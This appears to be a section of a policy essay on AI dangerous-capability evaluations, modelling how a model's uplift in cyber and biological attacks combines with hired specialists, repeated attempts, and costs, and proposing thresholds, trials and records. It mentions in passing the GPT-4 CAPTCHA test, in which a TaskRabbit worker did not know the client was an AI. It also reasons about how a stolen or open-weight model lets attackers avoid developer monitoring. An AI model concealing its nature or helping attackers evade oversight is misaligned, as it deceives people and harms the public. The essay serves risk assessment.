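Multiplying the rates uses all of this information. In biology, *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates how likely each step in a model's instructions is to work, multiplies the estimates and weights the result by expected casualties. The score is for someone who follows the instructions as written, so a trained biologist who noticed and replaced a bad step would do better than it suggests.

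Multiplying the steps' success rates also gives too low a result if there is more than one way to do a step. Anterola, Ball and colleagues explain the correction in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common danger thresholds for AI companies. If two routes each work 2% of the time and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. A helper is in effect another route. If the group keeps its own 2% chance and adds a specialist who succeeds half the time, its chance of passing the step is 1 − 0.98 × 0.5, or 51%.

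Repeated attempts have a similar effect. At 2% per attempt, a group that could try the fifth step 35 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as one attempt by the specialist. This works only if the attempts are independent, the group can tell when one has succeeded, and a failure doesn't destroy the earlier work. Some computer tasks may meet all three conditions, in which case repeated attempts can replace an expert. Laboratory work is less likely to meet them, because each attempt uses up materials and time.

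### When the helper could do everything

The assisted success rate avoids the main weakness of the first two rules, because it shows what the model could do if somebody else handled the bottleneck step. But it can exaggerate the danger. A result of 65.6% sounds alarming even if no one could supply the fifth step, or if the person supplying it could have done the whole project without the model.

The second possibility is the strongest reply to the objection from outside help. In the example, a specialist who can do each of the other four steps with 90% success has a 32.8% chance of finishing with or without the model. The model has an impressive assisted success rate but adds nothing. Evaluators therefore need to compare how often the helper succeeds with the model and without it.

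Even then, the model adds something if it can catch the specialist's mistakes. If the two failed independently and either could do a step after the other had failed, they would pass each of the first four steps 99% of the time and finish the project 48% of the time. These figures are probably too high, since a step that an expert fails is often hard for a model too.

The reply is weaker if the specialist has little time. Suppose each of the five steps takes the specialist a month. Working alone, the specialist can attempt one project in five months, with a 32.8% chance of success. If the model does the first four steps, the specialist can do the fifth step for five projects in the same period, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.33 to 1.64. The chance of success per project hasn't changed, but the model has made the specialist five times as productive. Alternatively, the specialist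 could spend all five months on the fifth step of one project. Five independent attempts at 50% each would raise the chance of finishing that project to about 64%.

How much the model helps in this way depends on how much of the specialist's time each step takes. If the fifth step took 16 weeks out of 20, the model could free only four weeks. The specialist could then attempt 1.25 projects in the time that one used to take, and expected successes would rise only from 0.33 to 0.41. The reply goes from mostly wrong to nearly right as the bottleneck takes up more of the specialist's time. The specialist would also need time to check the model's work, as GTG-1002's operators did.

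Secrecy also matters. An expert who does one step may not know what the project is for, just as the TaskRabbit worker didn't know that the client was an AI model, but an expert who does all five steps almost certainly will, and may refuse or go to the police. In that case, the expert's ability to do the whole project doesn't help the group, because the expert would only have agreed to do part of it. For a group with such an unwitting helper, the model raises the chance of success from 0.4% to 32.8%.

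The model can also reduce the number of people who know about the project. If a project needed five specialists and each had a 10% chance of exposing it, it would stay secret 59% of the time. With one specialist and a model, it would stay secret 90% of the time. But if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may notice what the group is doing, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. The advantage is therefore greatest with a stolen or open-weight model.

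Finally, the specialist's work may be reusable. One piece of attack software may be usable against many organisations, and a model can then carry out the other steps against all of them at once. A human specialist who could do every step well would still have to attack them one at a time. In biology, the physical work limits this kind of expansion more tightly.

The reply therefore works best for a single project with a willing expert whose time goes mostly into the hardest step. It is much less convincing for a campaign against many targets or when the expert would help with only one part.

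### Google DeepMind's cost framework

The fourth rule is to measure how much AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, proposed this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. (Mikel Rodriguez is not the Rodriguez who studied the novices' notebooks.) They argue that the main danger from advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods, with typical cyberattacks as the basket.

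They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence group. They then chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown software flaws. For each type, they identified the bottlenecks and chose tests of the skills those bottlenecks require. They planned to convert the results into estimates of cost saved.

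To check the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating thirteen historic attacks, such as WannaCry in 2017 and the SolarWinds intrusion in 2020. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers valued working time at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

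| Phase | Number of attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Carrying out the final objective | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling the compromised systems | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing the attacker's software | 2 | 3.2% |

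By this definition, the average attack had two or three bottlenecks. The most expensive phase accounted for only about a third of the cost, so a model that did everything else for free would have saved almost two thirds on average. A developer who looked for one decisive step would usually have oversimplified these attacks. But only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and a single unusual case could affect the averages. Without SolarWinds, for example, the share of the cost for carrying out the final objective falls to 11%.

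Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs. It solved 11, including 4 of the 8 easy challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges involving skills such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those involving exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly made attacks faster and larger in scale. This result is now historical, since OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in September 2026.

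The team published success rates and an illustration of where AI might lower costs, but it didn't calculate how much money Gemini would save. Success rates don't convert simply into savings. A model that solves 30% of the challenges for a phase might save an attacker almost nothing if somebody has to check every answer, or far more than 30% of the phase's cost if it solves the tasks that normally take the longest.

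### How a cheaper step changes the saving

The cost rule can account for outside help by treating it as a lower cost for one step. Under this rule, a weakest-link claim is a limit on how much a model can save. If an attack costs 100 units and the bottleneck accounts for 80 of them, a model that helps only with the other steps can save at most 20 units, or 20%.

Now suppose the attacker can buy the bottleneck step from somebody else for 10. The attack then costs 30 without the model, and a model that nearly eliminates the other 20 cuts the total by about two thirds. The model is no more capable than before and saves the same amount, but that amount is now most of the total cost.

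This is the reverse of the result for probabilities, where the helper left the ratio at 81 and changed the absolute gain. Probabilities multiply along a chain while costs add up, so a developer can't rely on ratios alone or differences alone under both rules. A more useful measure is how many attacks an actor with a fixed budget could afford. With 100 units, the attacker can afford one attack with no help, 1.25 with the model, 3.3 with the cheap step, and ten with both. The model adds a quarter of an attack on its own and almost seven attacks when the bottleneck is cheap.

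The price of one step could realistically fall a lot, as the spread of downloadable attack frameworks after GTG-1002 suggests. Prices can also differ greatly between actors. The experts in DeepMind's survey imagined a specialist who could do every phase given enough time, but a novice may be unable to do a phase however much they spend, or may not know anyone who sells it. Treating that phase as merely expensive would make the novice look more dangerous than they are.

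A model can also make an attack much cheaper without making it likely to succeed. The expected cost of one success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, accounts for both. In the five-step example, if an attempt costs 100 units, the expected cost per success is about 7,600 with the model alone. If the specialist charged another 100 units, each attempt would cost twice as much, but the expected cost per success would fall to about 610.

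### Economic work on chains

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models a similar chain in ordinary production, where a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. It is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, wages and output rise steeply with skill, and highly skilled workers end up working together because one person's careful work is worth more when colleagues don't spoil it.

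The same reasoning suggests that a model makes a helper more valuable. Suppose the five-step project is worth $1 million to the group if it succeeds. Without the model, the specialist raises the chance of success by 0.39 percentage points, so the group could reasonably pay up to about $3,900. With the model, the specialist adds 31.5 points and is worth about $315,000. A developer's own model may therefore make the groups the developer worries about willing to pay for specialists who would otherwise be too expensive.

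*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this kind of model to AI. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the quality of the final product depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. For example, a specialist can use the months saved by a model to make more attempts at the hardest step. The paper also shows that partial automation can raise a worker's income, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable.

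Two of their other results bear on how developers combine test scores. They warn against adding up how well machines do at separate tasks when the tasks depend on one another. In the five-step example, the average score with the model is 72%, but the group finishes only 1.3% of the time. They also find that it can make sense to automate several tasks together or not at all, even if machines improve gradually. In the same example, if the specialist does the fifth step and the model masters the other four one at a time, the chance of success rises from 0.4% to 1.2%, 3.6%, 10.9% and finally 32.8%. Two thirds of the gain comes from the last step the model masters. A developer that tested the model just before it mastered that step might reasonably but wrongly expect the next improvement to be small.

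The position of the assisted step in the chain matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, studied when firms should give several consecutive steps to AI. They found that when AI is already doing the surrounding steps, it can be worth giving it a step that a person would do better. In the data they examined, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. A group that uses a specialist for the last step of a harmful project has to hand over the work only once, but for a middle step the specialist also has to hand it back. Handovers between models can lose information, so a helper may be less useful in the middle of a chain than the assisted success rate suggests.

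These papers are about legal businesses, which can advertise for staff and enforce contracts. Criminals and weapons programmes have a harder time finding good partners, so the theories are a better guide to what a helper would be worth than to whether a group could find one.

### Quantitative risk models

Since 2025, several groups have tried to combine these considerations in numerical models of risk. The most extensive work is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), led by the non-profit SaferAI. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The team first estimates these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how AI would change them. A companion paper,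 *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to carry the experts' uncertainty through the calculation by repeatedly drawing values from the ranges they give.

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available at the time increased the total risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. This supports looking at more than the chance of completing one chain, because an AI model that left that chance unchanged could still do harm by letting attackers make more attempts.

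The estimates are very uncertain. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts did so for the others. The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success at a step. This is a problem for the redundant-helper reply, because its strength depends largely on how many more attempts an expert could make with the model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but hope that publishing them will show where experts disagree.

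None of their four factors directly represents a helper. A developer could account for one by changing the chance of success at a step, but would also need to estimate how many attackers have such help. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) suggests a way to do this by splitting the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack into the probability that an attacker has access to the necessary capabilities and the probability of success given that access.

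In the five-step example, suppose one group in ten has access to the specialist. With the model, the average chance of success across all groups is 0.1 × 32.8% + 0.9 × 1.3%, or about 4.5%. Roughly three quarters of the expected successes come from groups with a specialist. Those groups would account for most of the successes if more than about 4% of groups had one. A developer that tested only unaided actors because few people have expert help could therefore miss most of the danger.

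### Thresholds based on the whole chain or its bottlenecks

Anterola and colleagues use the same basic formula of attempts, chance of success and harm to propose minimum thresholds that every company would share. For cybersecurity, the lowest threshold depends on whether a model can complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack, within a fixed computing budget. Partial completion doesn't count, so a model that reliably got through 31 of the 32 steps would stay below the threshold.

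The rule is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold, so it requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method chosen, the lower end is above zero whenever a model has succeeded even once, so one completed attack is enough to trigger the threshold. Developers who wanted protection against luck would have to require a lower limit of, say, 5%.

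Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six general stages, and consider practical skill, physical work and access to materials the main obstacles at three of them. They propose a threshold that AI would cross if it raised the overall chance of success by an agreed factor, such as two, and most of the increase came from those three stages. Without the second condition, a model could cross the threshold just by being good at the parts that depend on information.

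They argue that improvements in those other parts would leave the overall chance unchanged. This isn't strictly true of a product, since tripling the success rate at one step triples the total no matter how low the other rates are. The absolute gain stays tiny only while the bottleneck remains. In the five-step example, the model doesn't help with the fifth step, so it would get no credit under a threshold of this kind, even though it adds 32 percentage points for groups that have a specialist to do that step.

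Anterola and colleagues recognise that automated laboratories and specialised biological software could change the bottlenecks, and they call the reassurance from a weak link a "monitored, time-limited assumption". Their estimates for the three difficult stages would reflect better equipment but might not reflect a hired specialist, because their categories run from novices to state programmes and a novice who has hired an expert doesn't fit neatly into any of them. They also conclude that nobody yet has the data to apply the biological threshold. Anthropic's trials with expert users come closest to covering the whole chain, but they aren't standardised and outsiders can't replicate them. Experts also haven't agreed on estimates for each stage.

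### A trial with four groups

An experiment could directly measure what these models have to estimate. Researchers would give everyone the same harmless task and randomly assign them to work with an AI model, a helper, both, or neither. Active Site's trial had only the two groups without a helper. Adding the other two would show how much the AI model contributes when somebody else can do the bottleneck step, and how much the helper could have achieved without it.

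If researchers let the helper perform only the bottleneck step, they can measure the benefit to an actor who hires a specialist for one job, but they can't test the objection that the specialist could have done everything. To test that, they would also have to let some helpers work on any step. They should record how many hours the helpers spend, because a model that leaves the success rate unchanged but halves an expert's working time could still let that expert take on twice as many projects. They would also need several helpers, since a trial with one expert assisting everyone would mostly measure that expert's ability.

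A trial like this might need fewer people than one without helpers. In the five-step example, if no specialist helped, researchers comparing participants with and without the model would need more than 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, because so few would finish even with the model. If a specialist did the fifth step, about 20 in each group would be enough. The saving depends on the model making a large difference to the other steps. But a trial without helpers can easily find no significant effect just because almost everybody fails at the same step.

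The researchers should decide in advance to report both the difference between the success rates and their ratio. In the example, the helper would make the difference 25 times as large but leave the ratio unchanged, so a reader who saw only the ratio might conclude that the helper had not changed the model's effect. Saving the participants' work after each step would also let the researchers tell whether people failed before the bottleneck, at it, or in the handover.

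### What to record in a threshold decision

Existing thresholds usually specify what a model must be able to do and sometimes whom it must help, such as the people with basic technical backgrounds in Anthropic's CB-1. A developer that relies on a model's failure at one step should also record its assumptions about who could do that step instead. The CAPTCHA test of GPT-4 shows what such a record could contain.

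| What to record | Entry for the CAPTCHA test |
|---|---|
| The actor's skills, resources and number of attempts | An agent with $250, a TaskRabbit login and a researcher operating its browser, in one attempt |
| The helper, and which other steps the helper could do | An online worker who could read the puzzles and could probably have opened the account alone |
| The price of the help | $28.64 |
| How easily the actor could find it | Through a public website, with the account open about 15 minutes after the worker's first greeting |
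| The result with the helper and the model | An open account, but no successful login |
| The result with the helper alone | Not measured |

The record shows that help was cheap and easy to find, and that the helper could probably have done this small task without GPT-4. The result would therefore be poor evidence that GPT-4 gave anyone an ability they lacked.

For a dangerous capability, the entries would often be ranges or expert estimates. A developer might say that a type of specialist charges between $50,000 and $200,000, that perhaps 5% of the relevant groups could recruit one, and that the specialist would need four months. Others could then challenge a particular number, which is hard if the developer says only that outside help is unlikely. The record should also include the date and the changes that would reopen the decision, such as a new tool that performs the step or a large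 drop in its price.

Some of these details could help attackers work out which step to buy and what to pay for it. A developer could publish its conclusion and general reasoning, and give the full record to AISI or another outside evaluator that can keep it confidential.
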